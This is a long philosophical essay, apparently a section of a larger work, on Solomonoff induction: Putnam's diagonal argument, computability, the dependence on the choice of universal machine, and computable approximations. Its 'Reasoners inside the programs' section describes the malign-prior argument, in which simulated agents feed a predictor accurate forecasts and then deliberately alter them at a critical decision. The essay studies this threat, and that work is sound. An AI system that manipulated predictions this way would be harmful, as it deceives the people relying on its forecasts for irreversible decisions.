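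Some defenders answer that a preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that a finite amount of probability must be divided among infinitely many possible complications. At most 100 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/100 or more, and at most a million can each have a millionth or more. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so whatever weights we choose, sufficiently long programs must get very little.

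This is correct, but someone could still give the highest weight to a 1,000-bit hypothesis, as long as the weights eventually shrink. The dialogue's sceptic also points out that the argument works for any way of counting complications, including the number of wheels and gears in a machine. The advocate partly concedes this and credits Solomonoff's theory with inspiring the argument, but as one LessWrong commenter complained, that doesn't answer the objection.

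Sterkenburg considers another reply, that we should include as many hypotheses as possible and weight them by simplicity. He answers that every prediction method corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, with short descriptions for whatever the method assigns high probability. Any method we can run is therefore biased towards simplicity in some sense, so the advice is empty unless it specifies which description lengths define simplicity.

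Defenders can also argue that the method learns quickly when the true hypothesis is short, because the regret bound depends on the weights. If the true hypothesis has a 20-bit header, M loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis does, whereas a prior that gave it a weight of 2^−1000 could lose 1,000 bits more. This difference matters most when data are scarce, the situation Duersch and Catanach designed their method for. It makes the razor useful if the world is simple by the chosen machine's standard, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is.

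Another commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue accepts this and defends a weaker position. When two rival explanations have each been written as the shortest program anyone can manage, the commenter argues, we should consider the shorter one more likely to be right, because rules of this kind have worked fairly well so far. That is a sensible reason to favour short programs, but it infers future success from past success, so it relies on induction and cannot justify induction.

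## Why no computable method can be universal

The universal prior offers guarantees, but no program can compute its predictions. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every universal method has this limitation. Putnam wrote the argument in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963. He directed it at Carnap's inductive logic, but it applies to any fixed method of prediction.

### Putnam's two requirements

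Putnam treated a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine and asked whether there could be a "cleverest possible" one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements:

1. The method learns every computable pattern. If some program writes the sequence, the probability that the method gives to the correct next bit approaches 1.
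2. The method is computable. A program can work out its probabilities from the data so far.

Putnam defended the first requirement by claiming that scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a formal reconstruction of their reasoning should too. The second requirement is weak because it allows unlimited time and memory. By the Church–Turing thesis, a rule that no program can follow hardly counts as a method.

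To prove the conflict, take any computable method and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time. At each step, compute the probabilities that the method gives to 0 and to 1. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. Write down a bit with such a probability, choosing 0 if they are equal. A program can follow these instructions by running the method at each step, so the sequence is computable. But the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern. (If the program can compute probabilities only to within a small margin, it may have to accept a bit with a probability of up to 0.51, say, which makes no difference to the result.)

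Here is the construction for Carnap's 1950 function, also known as Laplace's rule, which gives a 0 the probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) after n zeros in t bits:

| Data so far | Probability of a 0 | Bit we write | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

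The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 010101…, which the small machine with three headers learned within a few bits. But that machine's mixture is also computable, so some sequence defeats it too. If we rescale its three weights to add up to 1, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 11/13 at the start, so we write a 1. This eliminates "all zeros" and "alternate", leaving the fair coin, which gives every later bit a probability of 1/2. We write 0 at each of these ties, and the mixture never learns the resulting sequence, 10000…. If we added a 4-bit header for that sequence, the construction would produce 11000… instead.

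No single sequence defeats every method, because each of these sequences has a program, and a predictor that uses it gets every bit right. The defeated method incurs a loss of at least 1 bit at every step, so its regret relative to that predictor grows without limit. A computable method therefore cannot be universal in either the reliability or the optimality sense.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the same construction proves M is not computable. If M were computable, we could build a computable sequence whose first t bits had a probability of at most 2^−t under M. But that sequence would be a hypothesis in the mixture with some fixed weight, and by domination, M's probability for its first t bits could never fall below that weight. If the weight were 2^−1000, the two bounds would contradict each other at the 1,001st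 bit.

### Adding hypotheses along the way

Putnam believed that working scientists avoid the conflict. On his account of the hypothetico-deductive method, people propose hypotheses over time, and a scientist predicts with the earliest one that still fits the data, a rule that is easy to compute. If somebody ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist will eventually adopt it and never have to give it up.

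But it works only if somebody supplies the right hypotheses. In 1994, Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour argued that no program can list all the computable patterns without also listing programs that stop producing predictions, so a complete supply of usable hypotheses is incomputable. They asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same help. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian can also take in hypotheses as people propose them, so Putnam had not found a weakness specific to probability. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the program and the scientist's rule together form one computable method, and the construction defeats it. This is true even if the program checks its own record and generates new hypotheses when the old ones fail.

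The argument therefore concerns the half of abduction that generates hypotheses. According to Sterkenburg, either science is "fundamentally unable to discover some computable patterns", or science is incomputable. The argument also applies to Peirce's instinct for guessing if a program could reproduce that instinct, and Putnam's proof gives no reason to believe that none could.

Carnap preferred to give up the first requirement. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He would consider only laws of finite span, under which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, and that an adequate reconstruction of them should too.

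Carnap also imagined a true hypothesis that scientists never adopt, because at every moment a simpler one fits the data equally well. This requires infinitely many simpler hypotheses, but Sterkenburg points out that a prior cannot rank infinitely many hypotheses above the true one, since only finitely many can have at least as much weight as it does. Carnap's restriction to plausible laws is more defensible, but an advocate of the reduction claim who adopts it must give up the idea that a universal machine covers every hypothesis worth having.

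### Levin's way round

Levin kept the first requirement and relaxed the second. His approach has a model in the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number: f1, f2, f3 and so on. We could then define a new function, g(n) = fn(n) + 1. It is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from f1 at 1, f2 at 2, and so on. It is therefore missing from the list, so no program can produce such a list. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, if we write the functions as the rows of a table and the inputs as its columns, g changes every entry on the diagonal.

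The argument does not apply to partial computable functions, which may run for ever on some inputs. We can list them by listing all programs. The function g is then on the list itself, say in 50th place. Its program never stops on the input 50, so g(50) has no value, and the requirement that g(50) equal g(50) + 1 leads to no contradiction.

Computable probability measures are like the functions that always give an answer, and by Putnam's argument none of them dominates all the others. The wider class of semicomputable semimeasures contains a member, M, that dominates the whole class. Putnam's sequence can't be built against M because that requires knowing which continuation has the lower probability. The estimates of M(x0) and M(x1) can both still rise, so the one that is lower now may later be higher.

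This escape depends on M's probabilities for the next bit adding up to less than 1. Suppose we had rising estimates for a true probability measure, and they had reached 0.60 for a first bit of 0 and 0.39 for a first bit of 1. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of a 0 lies between 0.60 and 0.61. By waiting, we could make this interval as narrow as we liked. A semicomputable measure is therefore always computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. With M, some of the remaining 0.01 may never go to either bit, so the interval need not shrink to zero.

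### Why the escape fails for prediction

To predict the next bit, we need the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and our estimate of this ratio can fall even though our estimates of M(x1) and M(x) never do. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.03 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), so the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.75. If the computer then finds more programs that write x followed by a 0, with a combined weight of 0.02, the estimate for M(x) rises to 0.06 and the predicted probability of a 1 drops to 0.5.

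Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can avoid such reversals. Their proof starts from a known sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, yet M's probability for the copies keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed amount. If M's predictions were semicomputable, we could build a semicomputable semimeasure that followed M on the odd positions and predicted the copies with certainty. The probability it assigned to this sequence would exceed M's by a factor that grows without limit as the sequence lengthens, which domination rules out.

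Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which stays closer to Putnam's:

1. Assume that a program can approximate M(1 | x) from below for every string x.
2. Run these approximations side by side for the empty string, 1, 11, 111 and so on, until one of them exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns the sequence that consists only of ones. Write that many ones, then a 0.
3. Look for a further run of ones after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must also happen, because a sequence with one 0 followed by endless ones is computable too. Write the run, then another 0.
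4. Continue in this way for ever.

The result is a computable sequence of runs of ones separated by single zeros. M gives each zero a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many zeros, so M's predictions do not converge on this sequence. But M's predictions converge on every computable sequence, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

The proof works because a rising estimate can show that a probability is above 1/2, although it can never show that one is 1/2 or less. In his original second requirement, Putnam asked for little more than this, only that we can compute how many further ones would raise the probability of another 1 above 1/2. Later authors replaced it with the stronger and simpler requirement that the method be computable. Sterkenburg therefore treats the result as a direct consequence of Putnam's argument, which Levin's framework had seemed to evade.

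### The ladder of computability

The versions of the prior fall at different levels of the computability hierarchy. The table is based on Leike and Hutter's results.

| Level | What an ordinary program can provide | Versions of the prior whose lowest level this is |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Estimates as accurate as we like, with a known error | None |
| Semicomputable | Estimates that only rise towards the true value | M(x) |
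| Limit-computable | Estimates that may rise and fall but converge to the true value | M's predictions; the normalised prior and its predictions |
| Higher levels | No procedure that is sure to converge to the true value | On some universal machines, the measure mixture and its predictions, normalised or not |

The measure mixture is M without the contributions of programs that write only a finite number of bits. Using it would stop the leak and let us normalise the prior by multiplying it by a single constant. But we would have to know which programs go on writing for ever, and running a program for a finite time doesn't always tell us, because it may later stop writing or start again. Solomonoff's step-by-step normalisation doesn't require this knowledge.

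Leike and Hutter hold that a theoretical ideal of learning is useless unless an ordinary machine can approximate it, so it must be at least limit-computable. M's predictions meet this standard, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that Hutter's agent AIXI, in its usual form, does not.

Accepting limit-computable predictors as methods would not restore universality. A halting oracle, which reports whether any given program stops, would let us compute every limit-computable function to within a known error, including M's predictions. We could then build Putnam's sequence against M by always writing a bit to which M gives a probability of 1/2 or less. Another limit-computable predictor would get every bit of this sequence right, while M's loss would be at least 1 bit at each step. The same construction works against every other limit-computable predictor.

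The same problem arises with a stronger oracle, which reports whether machines with the first oracle stop. Predictors with this oracle can compute more, but so can whoever builds the sequence. Accepting only predictors whose predictions are semicomputable, a class that lies between levels, doesn't help either, because the runs of ones defeat each of them. Sterkenburg concludes that no level contains a predictor that is optimal among all the predictors at that level.

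M's regret bound still holds, but only relative to predictors whose probabilities for whole strings are semicomputable. Sterkenburg objects that this is hardly a natural definition of a possible prediction method, because a forecaster gives the probability of the next bit, and that probability may not be semicomputable.

### When to stop

Suppose a forecaster must announce by midnight the probability that the next bit will be a 1. She runs a program that approximates M's prediction, and it shows 0.75 at six o'clock, 0.50 at eight and 0.81 at ten. The estimates will converge, but she has to stop without knowing whether the latest one is nearly right or whether the program was about to find a group of short programs that would bring it down to 0.1.

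She could use a stopping rule that a program can follow, such as stopping after a billion steps (time-bounded versions of the prior use a rule of this sort) or once the estimate has stayed the same for an hour. But the approximation and the rule would then form a computable predictor, which some computable sequence defeats. She would escape this argument if no program could reproduce her decisions about when to stop. But Sterkenburg points out that this would undermine the claim that M is within reach of computable means, which was the reason for accepting a limit-computable method.

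A longer deadline doesn't solve the problem, because no computable formula gives a deadline that is always long enough, even for an accuracy of only 0.01. With such a formula, we could compute M's predictions closely enough to build a computable sequence on which M never gave the correct next bit a probability much above 1/2. But M learns every computable sequence, so the formula cannot exist.

### Compromise or impossibility?

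Defenders and critics of Solomonoff's method accept the same theorems but draw different conclusions. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that an optimal strategy, if there is one, cannot be computable. On this view, it is unfair to criticize M for being incomputable, because anything that did the same job would be too. One can then regard M as the best available compromise, since it learns every computable pattern and is low in the hierarchy of incomputability. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and suggest that Solomonoff has solved the problem of formally defining the best inductive reasoning.

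Sterkenburg answers that we could just as well call this a failure on both counts, because M is not computable and is optimal relative to an unnatural class of competitors. If both of Putnam's conditions are requirements, there is no universal method, even if some methods come close.

He also doubts that the compromise is coherent. If we no longer mind that the method is incomputable, a plain mixture over all computable measures is just as reliable for computable sources, loses no probability and needs no semimeasures. If we accept the normalised prior because it is limit-computable, he asks why we should not prefer a mixture over all limit-computable measures. A defender can answer that such a mixture would not itself be limit-computable, so ordinary programs could not approximate it. This is a good reason to stop at the limit-computable level, but it does not remove the forecaster's difficulty.

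Sterkenburg's verdict is stronger if a method must be something a reasoner can follow. Hintikka's point is still a defense of M as a definition of ideal belief, because an ideal can be worth stating even if nobody can meet it. But the feasibility claim also requires evidence that reasoners who come closer to M predict better, and convergence in the unlimited long run doesn't provide that evidence.

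Putnam's theorem doesn't show that a good computable method will often fail in practice. Laplace's rule fails on a simple alternating sequence, but the sequence built to defeat a more sophisticated predictor is generated by a program that runs the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. Few natural processes are likely to do that, though an opponent with a copy of the predictor could. If human reasoning is computable, the same limitation applies to scientists, so the theorem is no evidence that human abduction can do better.

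## How far the answer depends on the choice of universal machine

Choosing a universal machine means choosing how much weight each hypothesis starts with, so two people who choose different machines can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Defenders of the universal prior reply that the difference is limited and that more evidence eventually removes it. Sound theorems support both replies, but neither limits the disagreement over any particular body of evidence.

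### The invariance theorem

Suppose the header that makes one universal machine, U, imitate another, V, is c bits long. If we put it in front of V's shortest program for a string x, U will also produce x, so for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the string. By the same reasoning, U's prior gives every string at least 2^−c times the probability that V's prior gives it, so universal priors dominate one another.

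If each machine can imitate the other with a 1,000-bit header, their complexities for a billion-bit string differ by at most 1,000 bits, a millionth of its length. But Sterkenburg points out that we have to fix the two machines first for the difference per bit to shrink towards zero as strings get longer. If we start with a particular string instead, we can find machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

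For example, U's shortest program for a string of a million patternless bits is about a million bits long. We can build a machine V that writes this string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of its input as a program for U. V is universal, and its shortest program for the string is one bit long. The theorem still holds, because the header that makes U imitate V has to contain the million bits. In the same way, we can give any hypothesis a one-bit header, and so a weight of 1/2, before seeing any evidence.

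### Green and grue in bits

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how such choices affect ordinary predictions. Suppose all the emeralds observed so far are green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Those emeralds are also grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that the next one will be blue.

Whether the universal prior favours green as the simpler hypothesis depends on what the programming language treats as basic. In Python, Neth writes a two-line program for endless zeros and a six-line program for ten zeros followed by endless ones.

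Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and suppose the first ten emeralds are green. On one universal machine, which we can call the green machine, the shortest program for endless zeros has 5 bits and the shortest for ten zeros followed by endless ones has 15. The odds are then 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of endless zeros.

A grue machine runs the green machine's programs but swaps 0s and 1s from the eleventh output bit onwards. On this machine, the 5-bit program writes ten zeros followed by ones, and the 15-bit program writes endless zeros. The grue machine is still universal, because we can make it write any given string by running the green machine's program for the swapped version of that string.

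| | Green machine | Grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program for endless zeros | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Program for ten zeros, then ones | 15 bits | 5 bits |
| Probability that the eleventh emerald is green, if these are the only hypotheses | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first ten emeralds do not change the odds on either machine, because both hypotheses gave each of those zeros a probability of 1. The eleventh rules out one of the hypotheses. If it is green, the grue hypothesis is false, and someone who used the grue machine has a log loss of about 10 bits on that prediction. But all the emeralds after the eleventh, or after the thousandth, might still be blue. For every such hypothesis, there is a machine that swaps the bits from that point on and so gives the hypothesis a short program.

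Any one machine makes only a finite number of mistakes. The grue machine, for example, has a 15-bit program for endless zeros, so by the regret bound its prior can give the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less at most 15 times. However, for any fixed body of evidence, there are always other universal machines that still predict wrongly. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short string and any finite continuation, we can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

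### Convergence and its limits

Rathmanner and Hutter add that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Neth calls the argument for this the convergence reply. It assumes that a computable process generates the data and that the priors are normalised. Universal priors dominate one another, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to any two of them. With probability 1, people who start with different machines will eventually make nearly the same predictions about all future data. Neth argues that this guarantee fails for computable approximations, and nobody knows whether universal inductors dominate one another.

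The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. "Short" here means short relative to the header one machine needs to imitate the other, and that header can be any length. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run agreement makes the method objective in some sense, but notes that we still have no argument for expecting the next emerald to be green after a finite number of green ones.

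Sterkenburg reports that for any two different universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences are not computable, because every universal prior learns every computable sequence. Neth regards such exceptions as a general feature of Bayesian convergence theorems, not a particular problem for Solomonoff's method.

A more serious problem for abduction is that the priors converge only in their predictions. The coin in the earlier example may have had a 3/4 chance of landing on 1 on its first toss but is otherwise fair. Suppose that "always fair" has a header 10 bits shorter than "first toss biased" on Ann's machine and 10 bits longer on Bob's. If the first toss is a 1, Ann's odds are about 683 to 1 that the coin was always fair, and Bob's are 1,536 to 1 that the first toss was biased. Later tosses don't change these odds, so if these are the only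 hypotheses, Ann and Bob will make the same predictions about every later toss but never agree on why the first one came up 1.

### Is there a natural machine?

The grue machine looks contrived, but it does as well as the green machine on one possible test for excluding unnatural machines. The test is whether other machines can imitate a given machine using a short header. The header "swap the bits from the eleventh onwards" makes the green machine imitate the grue machine. The same header makes the grue machine imitate the green one, because swapping the bits twice restores them.

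Goodman found the same symmetry in language. Let "bleen" mean blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. "Grue" and "bleen" seem odd to us because their definitions mention observation. But someone who grew up with them would have to define "green" as grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed.

Even if we restricted ourselves to programming languages that people use, these would still differ a great deal. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) lists 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes as possible lengths for a program specifying Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die by a simple rule. The length depends on the universal machine, and the gap between the shortest and the longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits. If these were the shortest programs on two machines, the weight of the same simulation would differ by a factor of 2^720.

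Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a natural machine. They consider looking for a natural way of encoding things instead, but conclude the core problem remains. The LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether our failure to define complexity without such a free parameter means that complexity is subjective. Sterkenburg allows that someone may have a good argument for a particular machine. But the theory supports all universal priors equally, because all are universally reliable. An argument for one of them must therefore come from outside the theory, and he suspects it would look like an argument for particular inductive assumptions.

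Solomonoff came to accept this and regarded the choice of machine as the place where prior knowledge enters. A chemist, for example, could use a machine with the periodic table built in, so that chemical hypotheses have short headers. This is closer to how scientists work, since they all start with some knowledge. But it changes the reduction claim, because some of the judgement that the prior was supposed to replace now goes into building the machine.

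Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways of adding background knowledge without redesigning the machine. We can give it to the machine as an extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis relative to it, which suits a partial theory we already trust. Or we can put it in front of the data as earlier observations. In the extreme case, the string would begin with all of scientific knowledge and be so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions.

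They illustrate the value of past data with a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before the image first appears, the bound on the method's total error is on the order of a million. After it has appeared once, the bound on future errors is very small, because the rule is now just to copy the image. But this bound includes a constant that depends on the machine, and one could design a machine on which "copy it again" is a long program.

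Adding all of science to the string is a good remedy if we choose the machine first and it can imitate other reasonable machines with headers of a few thousand bits, because science contains far more data than that. But the remedy does not exclude a machine that swaps the bits right after the last entry in the scientific record. Nobody would choose such a machine, but we reject it because we already expect nature to continue as before.

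### What goes into the string

We also have to choose how to encode the evidence as bits. Neth mentions that we can represent the state of the stock market as a binary sequence in many ways, and that our predictions will depend on which we choose. He sets this aside because the choice of machine raises the same problem more directly.

Some changes of encoding have exactly the same effect as a change of machine. Suppose we keep the green machine but write 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for a bleen one, counting the first ten as already observed. If all the emeralds are green, the record is ten zeros followed by ones. The green machine needs 15 bits for this, just as the grue machine needs 15 bits for endless zeros. If programs can convert each record into the other, the invariance theorem also limits the difference between the two encodings.

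The theorem gives no such protection if one record leaves something out. Suppose one analyst writes 1 for each day share prices rise and 0 for each day they fall, while another records every price to the penny. Nobody can recover the prices from the first record. A hypothesis about the size of market crashes would gain or lose weight on the second record, but the first contains no sizes to test it against. The convergence theorem concerns two priors on the same string, so it doesn't apply to these analysts. Deciding what to record is also part of abduction. A doctor who doesn't note where a patient has travelled may never collect the evidence that points to malaria.

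### Reasoners inside the programs

In the grue example, somebody had to build a strange machine to give the wrong hypothesis a short program. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even on an ordinary machine, much of the universal prior's weight may belong to programs that make accurate predictions until an important moment and then change them on purpose. Xu sets out the argument using the example of someone who uses the prior to predict what a person will type. In outline, it goes as follows:

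1. A program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it runs. A program that simulates an entire universe can therefore have a high weight if that universe has simple laws and a simple starting state.
2. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that the rule of the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading out bits would take about 16 bytes in all. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such universes.
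3. Some inhabitants of these universes realise that their world has simple laws, and so contributes to the universal prior. They work out which parts of it a short program would be likely to read as output, and take control of those parts.
4. Some of them want to influence other universes. They look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and output accurate predictions of those people's data.
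5. The inhabitants' program may be shorter than an honest one. The honest program simulates our universe and then has to pick out one person's typing from everything in it, which takes many bits. The inhabitants can work out for themselves which data matter, so their program doesn't need to include this information.
6. If so, their program has more weight than the honest one when the important decision comes. They can then change the prediction to suit their own aims.

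Xu concludes that the inhabitants of such universes would quite likely control a non-trivial share of the prior on important decisions.

The choice of machine also matters to the argument, because the inhabitants do best to concentrate on people whose machine gives the inhabitants' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use such a machine, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the inhabitants would gain an advantage equivalent to shortening their program by about 30 to 40 bits.

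Their program works like a grue hypothesis, since it agrees with the honest program on all the data so far and differs later. According to Xu, the program doesn't need extra length to specify when to switch, because the inhabitants of the universe it simulates choose the moment. The program contains only the laws and starting state of that universe and a rule for reading out bits.

The theorems about prediction do not rule this out. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and the inhabitants' program has 990, so the prior favours the inhabitants' program by 1,024 to 1. When that program makes a confident false prediction, the prior incurs a loss of about 10 bits, the inhabitants' program is eliminated, and the honest program guides predictions from then on. The regret bound allows a total loss of 1,000 bits, so it permits this error and many more like it. But even one such error may do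 serious harm if the prediction guided an irreversible decision.

### Objections and recent replies

One objection is that nothing in the inhabitants' universe shows them which parts of it a program reads as output. Xu also considers the objection that the simplest programs would start reading at the beginning of time, before any life exists. He replies, following Christiano, that the same difficulty applies to the honest program, which also has to start reading at a particular time and place. The inhabitants' program only has to be simple relative to others that predict equally well.

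The inhabitants would also need enormous computing power to simulate other universes. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but the inhabitants live in a computable universe and would have to anticipate a prior that no program can compute. They could only approximate it, and nobody has shown how good their approximation would need to be.

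Inhabitants of different universes might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu answers that weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. If none does, the inhabitants of each of a hundred equally influential universes could act with a probability of 1 per cent and get a hundredth of the gains on average.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi claims that the argument doesn't need the universal prior, and offers a more general argument in its place. If he is right, the problem isn't limited to Solomonoff's method, and anyone who thinks they might be living in a simulation has to deal with it.

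Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument on similar grounds. He thought that if the prior gives serious weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, perhaps we should too, in which case nobody has manipulated the prior. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly changes his view because the universal prior, like AIXI, does not treat the predictor as part of the universe. Under this prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A program that models our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to place the observer on an inhabited planet, with sensors attached to a brain or a robot. A program that works through simulators can omit most of these bits because the simulators are only interested in decision-makers.

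Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that makes the same point with program lengths. Suppose that the real planet and the simulators' civilisation are in universes with the same laws of physics. The program for each then needs those laws, starting conditions and directions to the right place. If the two programs are about equally long and the simulators run a trillion copies of the planet, each with about the same weight as the original, the copies together have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

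Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he lists many conditions it must meet. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because specifying a very late time could take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. He also expects the simulation hypothesis to lose weight slowly as important moments pass without interference. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

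This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check it, because it depends on the relative lengths of two programs that nobody can write. Xu and Dai describe gains of about 30 to 40 bits, while Xu's byte counts for the Game of Life alone differ by 720 bits between machines. The argument could therefore succeed on one machine and fail on another.

Some researchers have looked for a prior that would avoid the problem. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a version of induction that takes into account that it is running on a physical computer. But aliens could build real planets like ours, with real computers running the same method, and control the data those computers receive. The post also considers giving more weight to computers whose decisions affect more of the universe, but this would require knowing which parts of the universe matter before learning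 anything about it.

One commenter on the post suggests letting programs refer to the predictor's own source code without adding much to their length. A program could then locate the observer by searching for the place where that code is running, which would remove much of the honest program's disadvantage. This amounts to choosing a machine with some prior knowledge built in, as Solomonoff recommended. The commenter expects the change only to make the honest program comparable in probability to the malicious ones, so the predictor would still have to act without knowing which was correct.

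## Computable approximations and the dilemma they create

Nobody can compute the universal prior, but people can approximate it by limiting the length and running time of programs, giving slower programs less weight, or replacing the universal machine with a weaker one. Each method gives up part of what Solomonoff's theorems guarantee. Neth argues that this loss also undermines the usual reply to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine.

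### Limits on length and time

The simplest approximation runs every program of up to L bits for T steps and adds up the weights of those that write x. The total never exceeds M(x), and it rises towards M(x) as L and T increase. The running time also grows quickly. At a billion steps a second, it takes about 25 days to run all programs of up to 30 bits for a million steps each. With a limit of 40 bits, it takes about 70 years.

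The approximation keeps part of the regret bound. If a 20-bit program writes the data within T steps, the total is at least 2^−20, so the approximation loses at most 20 bits on those data. But a program can't write more than T bits in T steps, so fixed limits work only for a finite amount of data.

Hypotheses about chance reach the length limit even sooner, because their programs include a copy of every outcome they leave to chance. On the small machine with three headers, a limit of 7 bits lets the 3-bit copying header write at most four bits. Almost every five-bit string then has a prior of 0, and the approximation can't predict what follows one. We can avoid this by applying the length limit only to the headers, or by raising both limits as the data arrive. But if a program can follow our schedule for raising them, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

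### Levin's universal search

Giving every program the same running time wastes most of the computation on long programs, which have little weight. Levin's universal search gives shorter programs more time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that proceeds in phases. Phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program therefore gets half as many steps for each extra bit of length, and twice as many in each new phase.

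Suppose a 10-bit program solves a problem in 1,000 steps. In phase 20 it gets 2^10 steps, or 1,024, which is enough. If no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the search finds the solution within about two million steps. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the general bound, which holds up to a constant factor:

search time ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × running time of A

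Here A can be any program that solves the problem, including the fastest. The factor 2^ℓ(A) is the same for every instance of the problem, but it is already about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

Dividing the time this way is essential. Achille and Soatto point out that picking programs at random, with short ones more likely, and running each to the end would have an infinite expected running time, even with an oracle to screen out programs that never stop. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of being picked may run for a million steps, which adds one step to the average, and infinitely many other programs add as much.

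The search needs a test for recognising a solution. In Pedro's puzzle about the missing sailors, the rules are simple enough that a program can quickly check whether a set of assumptions is consistent and implies the observation. Prediction has no such test, because a program that reproduces all the data so far may still get the next bit wrong.

Levin's search suggests a partial answer to Peirce's question about how people find good hypotheses within a few guesses. Solomonoff observed that experience lets us encode useful programs more briefly, for example by giving short names to pieces of code that have worked before. Every bit saved halves the search time. If experience shortens a 100-bit solution to 20 bits, the factor by which program length multiplies the search time falls from about 10^30 to about a million. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reports a small demonstration with the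 Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A program that reused code from earlier, simpler tasks learned to solve the puzzle for any number of discs.

### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber also proposed a prior that penalises slow programs. He assumed that a deterministic machine with limited resources computes the data we observe, so data that take a long time to compute should be rare. Specifically, he postulated that all the strings no program can compute within t steps have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Assuming a deterministic machine is stronger than Solomonoff's assumption, because it requires a program to determine the data themselves and not only their probabilities.

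The resulting speed prior is the probability that a machine with a limited budget of steps writes output beginning with x. When the budget runs out, a coin toss either doubles it or ends the run. When the program needs another input bit, a coin toss supplies the bit and the budget halves. Each input bit therefore counts against a program twice, because it halves both the program's probability and its step budget. Filan and colleagues show that a program p that takes t steps to write x contributes 2^−2ℓ(p)/t, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant in which it contributes 2^−ℓ(p)/t, so that length counts only once.

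The choice between these priors can change which explanation ranks highest. Suppose programs A and B both output the data. A is 10 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps (about a billion), while B is 25 bits long and runs for 2^10 (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^−10 | 2^−25 | A, by a factor of 2^15 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−50 | 2^−60 | A, by a factor of about 2^10 |
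| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^−40 | 2^−35 | B, by a factor of 2^5 |

The variant keeps a weaker form of the regret bound. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to write n bits, its weight is 2^−1000/n², so the prior's total log loss on its output is at most 1,000 + 2 log n bits. After a million bits of data, this bound is about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior.

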